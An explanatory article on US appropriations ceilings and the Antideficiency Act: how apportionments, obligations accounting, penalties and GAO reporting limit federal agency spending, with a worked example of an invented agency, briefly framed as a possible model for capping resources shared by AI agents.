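# Appropriations ceilings and the US Antideficiency Act as a model for capping the resources of AI units

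## How Congress sets a ceiling on an agency's spending

The Antideficiency Act is a group of United States statutes, the oldest from 1870, that bar federal officials from committing or spending more public money than Congress has granted. Without such a limit, an organisation that spends someone else's money can commit more than it received and leave the giver to pay. A department signs contracts and hires staff, uses up its grant by spring, and goes back to the legislature, which must then find more money or let the work stop. According to a 2026 Congressional Research Service report on government shutdowns, this was a longstanding practice when the first provisions passed, and Congress often paid. An overrun that leaves the legislature little choice but to grant more is called a coercive deficiency.

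Anyone who gives a group of AI agents a shared grant of money or computing power faces a problem similar to the one Congress has with agencies. The American rules, which have been in use for a century and a half, are one possible model for capping what such a group can use.

### The grant and its three limits

Under the Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend public money for a stated purpose, up to a stated amount, within a stated period.

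*Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) treats the fact that Congress alone controls public money as the striking feature of the arrangement. In England, Parliament declared in 1689 that the Crown could not raise money without its consent, but it still granted monarchs some revenues for their whole reign, which left them considerable financial independence. The US Appropriations Clause makes no such exception for the President, and the Constitution limits army appropriations to two years.

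An appropriation is a permission to spend, not a sum of cash. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) explains that the figure in an appropriation is an amount the agency may commit, and that the Treasury sets no money aside for it. The glossary is the standard vocabulary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and legal-opinion body of Congress. Because there is no separate fund to run out, nothing automatically stops an official from signing a contract that exceeds the limit, so other rules, and people to apply them, are needed to enforce it.

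GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2004) defines whether money is legally available by purpose, time and amount. Congress set all three when it gave the army roughly $39.5 billion for fiscal year 2020 for expenses "necessary for the operation and maintenance of the Army". Congress can also put a smaller ceiling inside a larger one. In 2019 it gave the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security $168 million, of which no more than $300,000 could be spent on confidential expenses such as payments to informants.

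The period may be one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September), several years, or unlimited. If it is fixed, the agency can use the money only for expenses it properly incurs within that period. *The Indispensable Red Book*, a magazine article from the National Contract Management Association, calls this the bona fide needs rule. Under this rule, an agency with money left over in September cannot simply buy next year's supplies.

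### Four stages between the law and the payment

An obligation is a commitment that legally binds the government to pay, such as a signed contract or an awarded grant. An expenditure is the payment that settles it. The payment can come many months after the obligation. The gap is short for salaries, because the agency generally incurs the obligation as its staff work, one pay period at a time.

Three parties limit what an agency may obligate. Congress sets the appropriation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, then divides the appropriation by quarter, by project or both. This division is called the apportionment, and it legally binds the agency. Finally, the head of the agency or a delegate divides the apportioned money among the agency's offices. Each office's share is called its allotment, and the allotments cannot total more than OMB has apportioned.

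According to GAO, apportionment is meant to keep an agency from using its money so fast that Congress would have to add more, and to get the best use out of the money. Of the three limits, only the appropriation is set outside the executive branch, though the Antideficiency Act also makes it unlawful to exceed an apportionment.

### One agency, one year, 100 million dollars

An invented agency, the River Survey, has a single one-year appropriation of $100 million for the necessary expenses of surveying rivers. OMB apportions $30 million for October to December, $25 million for each of the next two quarters and $20 million for the last. Money the agency doesn't use in one quarter remains available in the next. The director allots $18 million of the first $30 million to the field stations and the other $12 million to headquarters.

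Payroll costs $10 million a quarter, and the agency pays it as it falls due. The rest of the year goes as follows.

- **October to December.** The agency signs a $15 million contract for survey boats, with delivery and payment in August.
- **January to March.** It awards $15 million in grants to universities and pays out the first $5 million.
- **April to June.** It orders $14 million of laboratory equipment, for which no bill has yet come, and pays a further $5 million on the grants.
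- **July to September.** The boats arrive and the agency pays for them. It also orders $15 million of river gauges to replace ones that have failed.

All figures in the table are in millions of dollars. "Apportioned" means the amount that OMB has made available so far. "Left of the grant" is the appropriation minus all obligations, and "free to commit now" is the apportioned amount minus all obligations.

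| Point in the year | Granted | Apportioned | Obligated | Paid | Left of the grant | Free to commit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October, act in force | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| OMB opens the first quarter | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 31 December | 100 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| 31 March | 100 | 55 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 30 June | 100 | 80 | 74 | 40 | 26 | 6 |
| 30 September | 100 | 100 | 99 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
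| 1 October, money expired | 100 | 100 | 99 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| After the last bills | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The appropriation expires at the end of September, and the River Survey can no longer use the last $1 million for new commitments. It still owes $34 million on commitments it made during the year. For five more fiscal years, it may use the expired money to pay those bills and to correct its record of old obligations.

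### Why the ceiling counts obligations

By 30 June the agency has paid out $40 million of its $100 million grant and committed another $34 million, leaving $26 million uncommitted. If the ceiling counted only payments, the director would seem to have $60 million left. The director could then sign $60 million of new contracts over the summer, with payment due in the winter. Obligations would reach $134 million, but payments would still be under $100 million on 30 September, so the agency would have stayed within the ceiling all year.

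When the bills arrive, the government legally owes $34 million more than Congress granted, to contractors who did what they had promised. A limit on payments would now only stop the Treasury from paying a debt. Congress will very probably provide the money. Only a ceiling on obligations could have prevented the debt, because it applies in July, before anyone signs a contract. Federal agencies therefore keep their budget accounts on what GAO calls an obligations basis, recording a transaction when they place the order, regardless of when the goods or the invoice arrive.

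The method depends on someone recording the order, but an obligation exists once an official makes the commitment, whether or not anyone records it. Suppose a field manager at the River Survey signs a $3 million contract in May and tells no one, and the accountants find it in November. The agency may charge the contract to the expired appropriation, but only $1 million is left there. Its obligations for the year were actually $102 million, which is $2 million over the ceiling, although its accounts had shown it finishing the year just under it.

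### Keeping the agency from enlarging its own grant

A ceiling on obligations does little to limit an agency that can raise it by using money meant for another purpose or money from outside sources. Congress has passed laws against both practices, mostly after seeing agencies use them.

The Purpose Statute allows an agency to spend an appropriation only on its stated purposes, unless another law provides otherwise. Congress imposed a narrower version in 1797, when it voted money to finish two frigates, the *Constitution* and the *Constellation*. Prominent members of the House did not want either ship manned and sent to sea, and one of them, Representative Gallatin, warned that the President might pay for this from other military appropriations. Congress therefore restricted the money in that act to the purposes for which it was granted. The House declined to repeat the restriction a year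 later because some members feared it would hamper the War Department, but Congress enacted a permanent, government-wide version in 1809.

An appropriation cannot list every item an agency will need, so GAO reads each one as also covering necessary expenses that pass three tests. The expense must bear a reasonable relation to the appropriation's purpose, no law may prohibit it, and no other appropriation may cover it more specifically. Agencies have wide latitude on the first test. Stiff explains that GAO and the courts ask whether the agency's view of the connection is reasonable, not whether the expense was the best way to do the job.

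The third test prevents the use of a larger, more general appropriation to exceed a small, specific ceiling. In 2004 Nevada received $1 million that Congress had granted expressly for the state's part in licensing proceedings over a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. The state asked for more from a separate $190 million appropriation for nuclear waste disposal. A federal appeals court refused, holding that Congress had meant the $1 million to be all that Nevada received for the year, from any source.

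**Transfers.** An agency may not move money from one appropriation account to another unless a law authorises it. Transferred money keeps its original restrictions unless the authorising law provides otherwise. For example, one-year funds moved into an account with no time limit still expire at the end of their year.

An agency is much freer to move money within a single account. The Indian Health Service repeatedly told Congress that it was continuing a programme of clinical care for Native American children in the southwest, then closed the programme and reassigned its staff to a nationwide one. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency could decide how to divide a lump sum and that courts could not review its choice. Agency statements to Congress and committee reports are generally not binding unless their terms are written into a statute. An agency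 that departs from its plans risks straining relations with the members of Congress who will vote on its next appropriation, but Stiff treats this as a practical constraint, not a legal one.

What an agency can lawfully spend therefore depends heavily on how finely Congress divides the money. The River Survey spent $44 million on boats, laboratory equipment and gauges, and $55 million on payroll and grants. This was lawful because it had a single account of $100 million. If Congress had instead granted $70 million for operations and $30 million for equipment, the same spending would have exceeded the equipment account by $14 million, even though $15 million would have remained in the operations account and the total would still have been $99 million. Finer accounts give Congress more control but leave the agency less able to respond if a flood destroys its gauges.

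**The Miscellaneous Receipts Act.** The Supreme Court has held that the Appropriations Clause does not apply to money until it is in the Treasury. An agency that kept the money it collected could therefore, in principle, operate without appropriations from Congress, and for sixty years many agencies did so in part. In 1845 the officers who collected import duties took in about $30.9 million and passed on about $26.3 million, keeping the remaining 15% for expenses and other payments. Congress ended the practice, at least in law, with the Miscellaneous Receipts Act of 1849.

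The law now requires an official who receives money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything. The deadline is usually three days, and officials who miss it can lose their jobs. If the River Survey sells charts for $2 million, the money goes to the Treasury and the Survey's ceiling stays at $100 million.

An agency can break the rule without touching its appropriation, by having others pay on its behalf. In 2017 GAO found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had violated the law by arranging for its landlords to pay the commission's own bills. In an earlier case, the Federal Aviation Administration waived certain fees for airlines in return for their payments into a trust it controlled, to be spent on bus services to Dulles airport. A federal appeals court called this an end-run around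 the appropriations process, worth $3 million to the agency. An auditor who compared either agency's obligations with its appropriation would have seen nothing wrong.

### Money outside the annual acts

Congress can lift any of these rules by statute, and for a large part of federal spending it has chosen something looser than a yearly sum. A permanent appropriation stays in force until Congress changes it. Some appropriations provide "such sums as may be necessary" for a stated purpose, with no dollar ceiling. Some bodies may keep and spend what they charge. Certain immigration fees, for example, go into an account that remains available until the agency has spent it, and most government corporations operate from a revolving fund of their own receipts, usually with no annual appropriation. The Antideficiency Act still forbids such a body to obligate more than its fund holds, but this ceiling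 rises and falls with the body's receipts, and Congress does not vote on it each year.

Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress funds and controls through annual appropriations acts. In fiscal year 2025 it came to $1,872 billion of $7,010 billion in total outlays, or about 27%, with a projected share of about 25% for 2026, according to figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The share was about two thirds in 1962, according to data in the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). Most other spending goes to interest on the debt and benefits such as Social Security and Medicare. A few benefit programmes, including Medicaid, receive their money through the annual acts, but the amount appropriated is hardly a ceiling, because if it is too low, people who qualify may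 be able to go to court for what the law entitles them to.

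## The Antideficiency Act and the offices that enforce it

For its first eighty years the federal government had no general statute that stopped officials from exceeding an appropriation. In 1794 Congress appropriated $800 to cover a shortfall in the previous year's money for "extra-services of clerks" in the Secretary of State's office. *The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150* (Candreva 2019) quotes the entry as an early example of a bill that Congress felt compelled to pay. The clerks had already done the work, so a refusal would have hurt them and not the official who had asked for the work.

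For decades, agencies moved money between accounts as they pleased, and some borrowed on the assumption that later appropriations would cover the loans. These practices peaked after the Civil War, according to Pasachoff's *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes*, a law review article on the limits Congress places on executive spending.

### How the Act grew

The first version of the Act, passed in 1870, made it unlawful for "any department of the government" to spend more in a fiscal year than Congress had appropriated for that year, or to sign contracts for future payment above that amount. The ban on future commitments covered only contracts, although a government can owe money in other ways. The Act also applied to departments, and Congress did not add criminal penalties for individual officials until 1905. In the meantime, Candreva writes, agencies ignored the rule or exploited its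 loopholes, and the deficiency appropriations continued.

An agency could get round a spending limit by letting people work unpaid and leaving them to ask Congress for the money afterwards. This was possible because a worker with no contract may have no legal right to wages. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these "volunteers" were government employees whose own agencies had coerced them into extra work. In 1884, a group of temporary workers asked Congress for payment because the Interior Department's Indian Office had taken them on without the funds to pay them. Congress paid, but it also barred agencies from accepting voluntary services beyond what the law authorised.

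In 1905 Congress moved that ban into the Act and extended the ceiling from contracts to every kind of obligation. It also required apportionment, because under the 1870 law a department could still use up its annual funds months early and then ask Congress for more.

The 1905 law allowed waivers, and departments used them so freely that Congress restricted them in 1906. Candreva judges that the law had "some teeth" only then, thirty-six years after the original 1870 act. He reports no new evasion as the reason for the next revision, in 1950, which reworked the apportionment process and increased the civil and criminal penalties.

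The ban on voluntary services had always made an exception for emergencies involving human life or property. In 1980 the Attorney General and the Comptroller General concluded that most agencies must stop work during a lapse in appropriations. The scope of the exception then mattered much more, because it helped determine who kept working. In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception to exclude "ongoing, regular functions of government" unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. The same law barred officials from obligating money subject to automatic budget cuts.

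Pasachoff concludes that the Act now generally achieves its original goals, but she finds it weaker against newer strategies presidents have used to control spending, a problem its nineteenth-century drafters did not have in mind.

### The present text

Congress reworded and rearranged the Act in 1982 without intending to change its meaning. It is now in two parts of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. Sections 1341 to 1351 ban overspending and accepting voluntary services, and set the penalties for both. Sections 1511 to 1519 contain the rules on apportionment and the penalties for breaking them.

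**Section 1341** forbids any "officer or employee" of the government to make or authorise an obligation or expenditure above the amount available in an appropriation or fund. It also forbids them to commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. Candreva's examples include buying fourteen months of services with one-year money and spending more than a statutory cap allowed on renovating a general's quarters. An official can also break the rule without spending anything. OMB's *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025) explains that a contract promising to cover another party's unlimited losses is a violation. No appropriation is certain to cover an unlimited amount, so the contract breaks the rule even if no loss ever occurs.

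If Congress gives an agency money but forbids a particular use of it, the amount "available" for that use is zero. The Justice Department and GAO agree that an official who breaks a spending condition in the act that supplied the money has violated the Antideficiency Act, even if the agency spends far less than its total for the year.

GAO holds that an agency can violate the Antideficiency Act by ignoring a condition in a statute other than the one that made the money available. The Justice Department disagrees. Both consider ignoring the condition unlawful, but on the Justice Department's view it doesn't trigger the Antideficiency Act's penalties or its duty to report, and the other statute may have no penalties of its own. OMB refers agencies with such a case to a 2007 Justice Department opinion, which concerned light refreshments at Environmental Protection Agency conferences.

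Charging an expense to the wrong account does not necessarily violate the Act. Candreva imagines an agency that pays for a capital lease from its salaries account. If the agency notices the mistake while the capital account still has enough money, it can correct its books and has not violated the Act. If the capital account is empty by then, the agency has overspent it.

Section 1342 bans voluntary services. Because Congress was trying to prevent later claims for payment, the Justice Department reads the section as allowing truly gratuitous work, which is unlikely to lead to such claims. An appointee whose salary is fixed by statute may not agree to work unpaid, since the agreement would be invalid and the appointee could ask for the salary later. Where the law leaves the salary to the agency's discretion, or sets only a maximum, the appointee may work unpaid if both sides are clear about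 it.

Sections 1512 and 1513 govern apportionment. The U.S. Code assigns this duty to the President, and OMB carries it out. The agency submits its figures 40 days before the fiscal year begins, and OMB tells it the result 20 days before. If Congress passes the appropriation late, the agency has 15 days after enactment to submit its figures, and OMB has 30 days after enactment to give the result. OMB must review each apportionment at least four times a year. The courts apportion their own money, and the two houses of Congress are exempt.

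OMB may hold back part of an appropriation only for contingencies, for savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where a law specifically provides for it. It must report these reserves to Congress under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits the President's power to refuse to spend money Congress has appropriated. A 2022 law requires OMB to publish each apportionment within two business days of approval, including the footnotes, which are also legally binding.

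Section 1515 lets OMB release money at a rate that will exhaust it early if the cause is a pay rise, a law passed after the budget estimates went to Congress, or certain emergencies. Except for pay rises, OMB must immediately send Congress a detailed report, so Congress learns of the coming shortfall before the money runs out. The agency still may not exceed its appropriation.

Sections 1514 and 1517 extend the Act to limits inside the agency. The U.S. Code requires each agency head to issue regulations, subject to the President's approval, that keep obligations within the apportionment and make it possible to identify who was responsible for any excess. Officials may not exceed the apportionment or the limits in those regulations. OMB requires every agency to include its allotments among these limits, which makes that part of its internal budget legally binding.

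Suppose the River Survey's field stations commit $18.5 million in the first quarter against an allotment of $18 million, while headquarters commits only $6.5 million of its $12 million. The field stations' extra $500,000 is a violation, even though the agency as a whole has committed only $25 million of the $30 million that OMB released and still has $75 million of its appropriation uncommitted. The violation requires the same report to Congress as overrunning the whole appropriation, and the person responsible faces the same possible penalties.

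The director could have avoided the violation by moving half a million dollars from headquarters to the field stations beforehand. Allotments therefore constrain the staff who receive them much more than the director who sets them. But only OMB can raise the $30 million limit.

The rule on apportionments also covers bodies funded by their own receipts. If such a body commits more than OMB has apportioned from its revolving fund, it violates the Act, even if the fund holds enough to pay. It also generally may not commit income that it expects but has not yet received.

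### Penalties that fall on individuals

Under section 1349 of the U.S. Code, an official who breaks the bans in sections 1341 and 1342 is subject to "appropriate administrative discipline", which can include suspension without pay or removal from office. Section 1518 provides the same discipline for exceeding an apportionment or an allotment. Neither section requires intent, so an honest accounting mistake can lead to a reprimand.

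Knowingly and willfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Title 31 of the U.S. Code sets this penalty in section 1350 for violations of the general bans and in section 1519 for apportionment violations.

Under section 1351 of the U.S. Code and a matching clause in section 1517, the head of the agency must also immediately report any violation to the President and Congress, with all relevant facts and a statement of the actions taken. The agency head must send the Comptroller General a copy the same day. Congress added the copy requirement in 2004, and GAO informed agency heads of it in a circular letter, *Transmission of Antideficiency Act Reports to the Comptroller General*.

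None of these sections fines the agency or reduces its next appropriation. A fine on the agency would come out of money that Congress had granted for public work, and the official who caused the overrun would lose nothing. Personal liability also gives subordinates a reason to refuse when a superior wants them to sign a contract without the funds to cover it. Candreva writes that federal managers fear violations because of the possible consequences for themselves and their agencies and the burden of the investigations. This is a specialist's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the design of the law.

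The deterrent is probably weakest when an official's superiors want the overrun. The agency decides on discipline, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Both belong to the executive branch, whose spending the Act is meant to limit.

### Who can stop a transaction

Several offices share the work of enforcement, and most of them see a transaction only after it has happened.

| Office | Its part | Can it stop a transaction beforehand? |
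|---|---|---|
| Agency budget staff | Keep the accounts and check that money is available | Yes, if someone brings the transaction to them |
| OMB | Apportions the money and approves the agency's fund controls | It can release less money, but it doesn't approve individual contracts |
| Treasury | Credits appropriations to accounts by warrant and makes most payments | Only at the payment stage |
| Certifying officers | Approve payments and answer for them personally | They can stop the payment, but not the obligation |
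| Inspectors general | Audit and investigate within their own agency | No |
| GAO | Gives legal opinions and receives violation reports | No |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes, and interprets the law for the executive branch | No |

When an official is about to commit the government to spending money, the only people well placed to object usually work in the same agency. Budget staff can refuse to confirm that money is available, and a careful agency lets no one sign without that confirmation. If the official bypasses this internal control, no outside office has to consent before the government is obligated.

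The Treasury's warrant limits an agency's payments but does not stop the agency from taking on obligations. After an appropriation becomes law, the Treasury issues a warrant that credits the amount to the agency's account, and the agency can then draw on the account to pay its bills.

Certifying officers confirm that a bill is correct and lawful before the government pays it, and the disbursing officer may pay only with their certificate. Section 3528 of Title 31 makes certifying officers responsible for the legality of the payment, and they may have to repay an unlawful payment themselves. The Comptroller General can relieve an officer who could not reasonably have known the payment was unlawful or, in certain cases, one who acted in good faith.

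This may be a stronger incentive than the Antideficiency Act's criminal penalty, because the government doesn't have to prove that the officer broke the law on purpose. But it comes late, because the contractor may already have delivered the goods and have a claim against the government.

GAO is the only office in the table that answers to Congress. It gives legal opinions to Congress and to agencies, including on possible violations of the Act, as its *Appropriations Law* page describes. It cannot cancel a contract, discipline an official or bring a prosecution. Its opinions have an effect mainly by influencing the people who read them, especially the members of Congress who decide the agency's next appropriation.

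The law gives GAO one way to review a payment before it is made. Under section 3529 of Title 31, a certifying officer or the head of an agency can ask the Comptroller General whether the payment would be lawful. In 2025 OMB told agencies not to seek such decisions, even informally, and to ask their own general counsel, who can consult OMB's lawyers. The statute still allows these requests, but agencies that follow OMB's instruction will settle doubtful payments without prior review by anyone outside the executive branch.

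### From a hidden contract to a report to Congress

When the River Survey's accountants find the field manager's hidden $3 million contract in November, they have to be careful about paying it, because the Act covers expenditures as well as obligations. Paying more than the account holds would be a second violation. OMB tells agencies in this position to consult their lawyers and budget office immediately, and to contact OMB about what to do next. It says most agencies will not need a new appropriation to settle such a debt. The Survey will probably have to ask Congress for more money, because its obligations exceed its grant by $2 million. This is a small coercive deficiency. The Act makes it unlawful and holds someone responsible, but Congress is still under pressure to pay.

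The Survey must also work out when the violation occurred and who caused it. With the hidden contract included, its obligations stood at $77 million at the end of June, within the $80 million that OMB had released. They passed $100 million only near the end of September, through purchases and payroll that other people approved based on incorrect accounts. OMB defines a responsible official as someone whose action, or failure to act, was a proximate cause of the violation. Under that definition, the responsible official is probably the manager who concealed the contract, rather than whoever placed the last order of the year.

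The Survey must then consider intent. If it suspects that the manager broke the Act knowingly and willfully, it must send all its information to the Justice Department. If it decides otherwise, it must say so in its report. The agency therefore makes the first judgement on whether its own employee may have committed a crime. An inspector general's investigation can supply an independent account of the facts, and the agency must include any relevant report from that office.

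The head of the agency then prepares letters to the President, both houses of Congress and the Comptroller General, with a covering letter to the Director of OMB. The letters should be identical in substance. They give the account, the amount, the date and the cause, along with the responsible official's position and anything that person has said in mitigation. They also state the discipline imposed, assess the agency's fund controls and describe any new safeguards.

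OMB must clear the whole package in draft before any letter goes to Congress, GAO or the President. The Survey then sends the President's letter through OMB and the others directly to their recipients. The statute requires an immediate report but sets no number of days, and OMB's instructions set no deadline for clearance. Congress therefore receives official notice that an agency has exceeded its ceiling only after the President's budget office has reviewed the agency's account.

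OMB or GAO may alert an agency to a violation it has not discovered itself. If OMB suspects a violation, it can ask the agency to investigate or conduct an audit. If that inquiry finds a violation, the agency head must report it to Congress, even if he or she disagrees with the finding, and explain any disagreement in the report.

GAO's findings used to lead to a report in much the same way. *Antideficiency Act Background*, an explanatory page archived in 2009, stated that an agency still had to report a violation found by GAO even if it disagreed, and had to explain why. Under OMB's 2025 instructions, the agency sends GAO's opinion to OMB, and the agency and OMB determine whether a violation has occurred. If they conclude that none has, the agency need not report. OMB reasons that, under the separation of powers, a legal opinion from a legislative branch body cannot bind the executive.

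Suppose GAO, rather than the Survey's accountants, had found the hidden contract. GAO could tell Congress that the Survey had overspent by $2 million, and Congress could question the director or change the next appropriation. But if the Survey and OMB disputed the finding, the Survey would not send Congress a formal report on who was responsible, what discipline followed and how it would prevent another overrun.

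## Reported violations: how many, how large and how they were found

The reports that agencies must send to Congress are the main record of how often agencies break federal spending limits. GAO has published yearly summaries of these reports since fiscal year 2005. The summaries use the agencies' own accounts, which GAO does not audit (GAO, *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation*, 2026).

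Candreva studied every summary for fiscal years 2006 to 2017. The Defense Department rarely explained in its reports how it had found a violation, so he got that information through a freedom of information request.

### Twelve years of reports

Agencies filed 207 reports in those twelve years, or about 17 a year. One report can describe several violations, so Candreva counted unrelated errors separately and repetitions of the same error once. In 2006 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported 80 instances of a single mistake, which he counted as one violation. A 2016 report from the Department of Housing and Urban Development described 14 unrelated violations, and he counted all 14. He counted 228 violations in total, worth $9.9 billion.

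Of these, 58% broke section 1341, the ban on exceeding an appropriation or spending without one. Another 32% broke section 1517, which covers apportionments and limits inside the agency. A further 5% involved voluntary services, and agencies reported the remaining 5% under statutes outside the Act.

In 62 cases, the violation arose because an agency had charged the wrong type of account and the correct account no longer had enough money to fix the error. Most of these cases involved Defense Department offices that had bought capital items from an expense account. Small construction projects were a typical source of this error, because their cost could grow past the threshold for major construction under the law.

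Candreva linked 25 violations to spending decisions around the end of the fiscal year, 15 to misunderstandings of the agency's legal authority, and 14 to poor training or oversight. Officials who had reviewed dozens of internal investigations told him that violations usually involved good intentions, a poor grasp of the rules and pressure on the financial staff.

The Defense Department accounted for 115 of the 228 violations, or about half, which is close to its share of the discretionary budget. Housing and Urban Development had 18 and Homeland Security had eight. Thirty-eight federal bodies reported violations, 13 of them only once.

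The amounts were small compared with the budgets. Candreva calculated that violations at the eight agencies with more than three each totaled 0.062% of those agencies' combined discretionary budgets. For the River Survey's $100 million grant, that would be $62,000 a year. The share was highest at Housing and Urban Development, at 0.468%, and lowest at the Environmental Protection Agency, at 0.001%. At the Defense Department it was 0.028%.

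### Why some of the largest violations cost nothing extra

Three violations made up about $3.9 billion of the $9.9 billion, and according to Candreva none of them cost the taxpayer any more money.

- **NASA, $1.6 billion.** The space agency spent money before OMB had apportioned it. Congress had already appropriated the money, and OMB corrected the violation with a new apportionment.
- **Federal Housing Administration, $1.5 billion.** The agency was operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary appropriation that funds agencies until Congress passes the full-year act. It spent more than the temporary act allowed but well within the amount that Congress later granted for the year.
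- **Securities and Exchange Commission, $810 million.** The securities regulator funded a long lease one year at a time. It should have counted the full cost as an obligation when it signed. This put it far over its ceiling on paper but did not add to the cost of the lease.

The same lease error has occurred elsewhere. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2021 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2022) includes a $319.5 million violation by the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions. The corporation had signed two leases of more than 13 years each and recorded the cost in instalments.

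The dollar total is therefore a poor measure of both financial loss and how far an agency escaped control. The Federal Housing Administration overspent before Congress had settled the full-year amount. Congress would have faced a coercive deficiency if it had then granted less. NASA bypassed the apportionment meant to pace its spending.

### Years between the violation and the report

The Act requires an immediate report, but the median time from violation to report was four years. The average was 5.7 years, and the longest was 82 years. For 131 violations, Candreva could separate the time before discovery from the time after it. Agencies typically took two to three years to discover a violation and another two to three years to issue the final report. He writes that the Defense Department's own standard is 16 months from detection to report, half the 32-month median he found.

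Some violations stay hidden because nobody has a reason to look. In 2000 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed an insurance agreement in which it promised to cover another party's losses without limit. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2022 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2023) records that the department's lawyers noticed the clause while reviewing the agreement in August 2020. GAO received the department's report of the violation in October 2021.

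A report can also be delayed after the agency has written it. A federal office that coordinated natural gas projects in Alaska committed $210,000 without an apportionment. It wrote its report on 6 March 2015, the day before it was due to shut down. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2019 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2020), OMB sent GAO the report in November 2018, more than three and a half years later.

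Reporting delays show little sign of shortening. The median delay for the nine reports of fiscal year 2025 was just over five years, measured from the oldest violation in each report, as in Candreva's study. By the time Congress reads such a report, a one-year appropriation has long expired, and Congress can no longer change how the agency uses it.

### Who found the violations

Candreva could establish who had detected 129 of the 228 violations. Because of his information request, 102 of these were in the Defense Department.

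| Who found the violation | Defense | Other agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officers, contracting officers, lawyers and others responsible for the money | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| A superior office in the same organisation | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Internal auditors and inspectors general | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Whistleblowers | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GAO | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **102** | **27** | **129** |

Staff and managers found almost two thirds of these violations through ordinary checks and reviews. In at least six cases, the person who found the violation was new to the job, and often found it by questioning an existing practice.

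A case in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2023 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2023) closely resembles the River Survey's hidden contract. At the end of fiscal year 2021, an Agriculture Department programme that helps tree growers appeared to have $690.71 left. The following year the department discovered 34 signed contracts that county offices had never recorded. The programme had exceeded its apportionment by $1.6 million. The department held 19 technicians responsible.

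GAO found six of the 129 violations, or 5%, but most of the 129 were Defense Department violations. At the other agencies, GAO found five of 27, or 19%. If GAO's share in each group was the same for the remaining violations, it found about one in ten of all 228. The true share may be lower, because an agency is probably more likely to explain how a violation was found when GAO has already published the finding. If GAO found none beyond the six, its share was under 3%.

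Candreva concludes that the checks meant to prevent violations had failed in these cases, but that the checks meant to detect them were working. He also infers that employees feel safe reporting their own violations. The table only weakly supports that inference, because most of the errors in it were found by budget officers, superiors and auditors, and other people may have made them. The table also can't show how well detection works, because it includes only violations that someone found.

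### What happened to the people responsible

Agencies held 357 people responsible for the violations in Candreva's study. By the time of the formal report, 120 of them had left their agency, nearly all of whom faced no action. The most common response to the others was counselling, which agencies used 107 times. They also issued 70 reprimands or admonishments, ordered additional training 41 times and reassigned 11 people. There were ten demotions, eight suspensions and seven dismissals, so at most 25 people, or 7% of those responsible, received one of these more serious penalties.

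The penalty did not depend on the amount. After NASA's $1.6 billion violation, one employee received a letter of counselling, according to *The Antideficiency Act*, a primer from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suspended an employee for three days over a $79.70 violation. He had sent six work emails during a government shutdown after signing a notice that he was not to work.

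GAO's *Fiscal Year 2018 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2019) records another case, in which the Army imposed no formal discipline because it considered the stigma and the damage to the person's career sufficient punishment.

According to GAO, as cited by American Action Forum, no federal employee appears ever to have been prosecuted or convicted under the Act. Candreva found five people in the reports with criminal convictions, but these were for fraud, embezzlement, obstruction of justice or money laundering. In nearly every report he studied, the agency described the violation as unintentional. In seven of the nine summaries for fiscal year 2025, the agency found no knowing or willful intent, and the other two include no finding on intent. The only discipline of an individual in those nine summaries is one verbal counselling.

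Agencies changed their procedures more often than they disciplined individuals. They issued 126 new policies or operating procedures, trained other staff in 80 cases and reorganised offices in 24. There is some evidence that such changes last. In 2012 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the military departments had carried out and sustained 36 of 44 corrective actions.

### The count since 2017

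GAO's compilations for the eight fiscal years after Candreva's study list 91 reports, about 11 a year.

| Fiscal year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 |

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2024) contains nine reports, of which eight are new and one corrects an earlier report.

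The amounts vary far more than the number of reports. The nine reports for fiscal year 2024 total about $47 million, and the nine for 2025 total about $6.0 billion. The 2025 reports range from $38,667 at the National Science Foundation to $4.884 billion at the Export-Import Bank. The Export-Import Bank violation alone equals almost half the total for all 228 violations in Candreva's study.

Most of the long-run fall in reports had happened by 2013. Agencies filed about 20 a year from 2006 to 2012, and about 13 a year from 2013 to 2017. The Defense Department accounts for the fall, as its violations dropped from 13.6 a year to 4.0. Candreva connects this drop with the end of major combat in Iraq and Afghanistan and the return to simpler budgets. But reports arrive years after the spending, so the drop matches the end of the wars less closely than it appears to.

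Candreva's figures also imply that violations at all other agencies combined rose from about eight a year to about twelve. Even without the housing department's report of 14 violations, the later figure would be about nine. The overall decline is therefore weak evidence that agencies in general had become better at staying within their limits.

### Violations missing from the record

Candreva concludes that the Act still keeps agencies from overspending. His figures are consistent with that, but they include only violations that someone discovered and an agency reported. One violation in his data went undetected for 79 years, so others very probably remain undiscovered.

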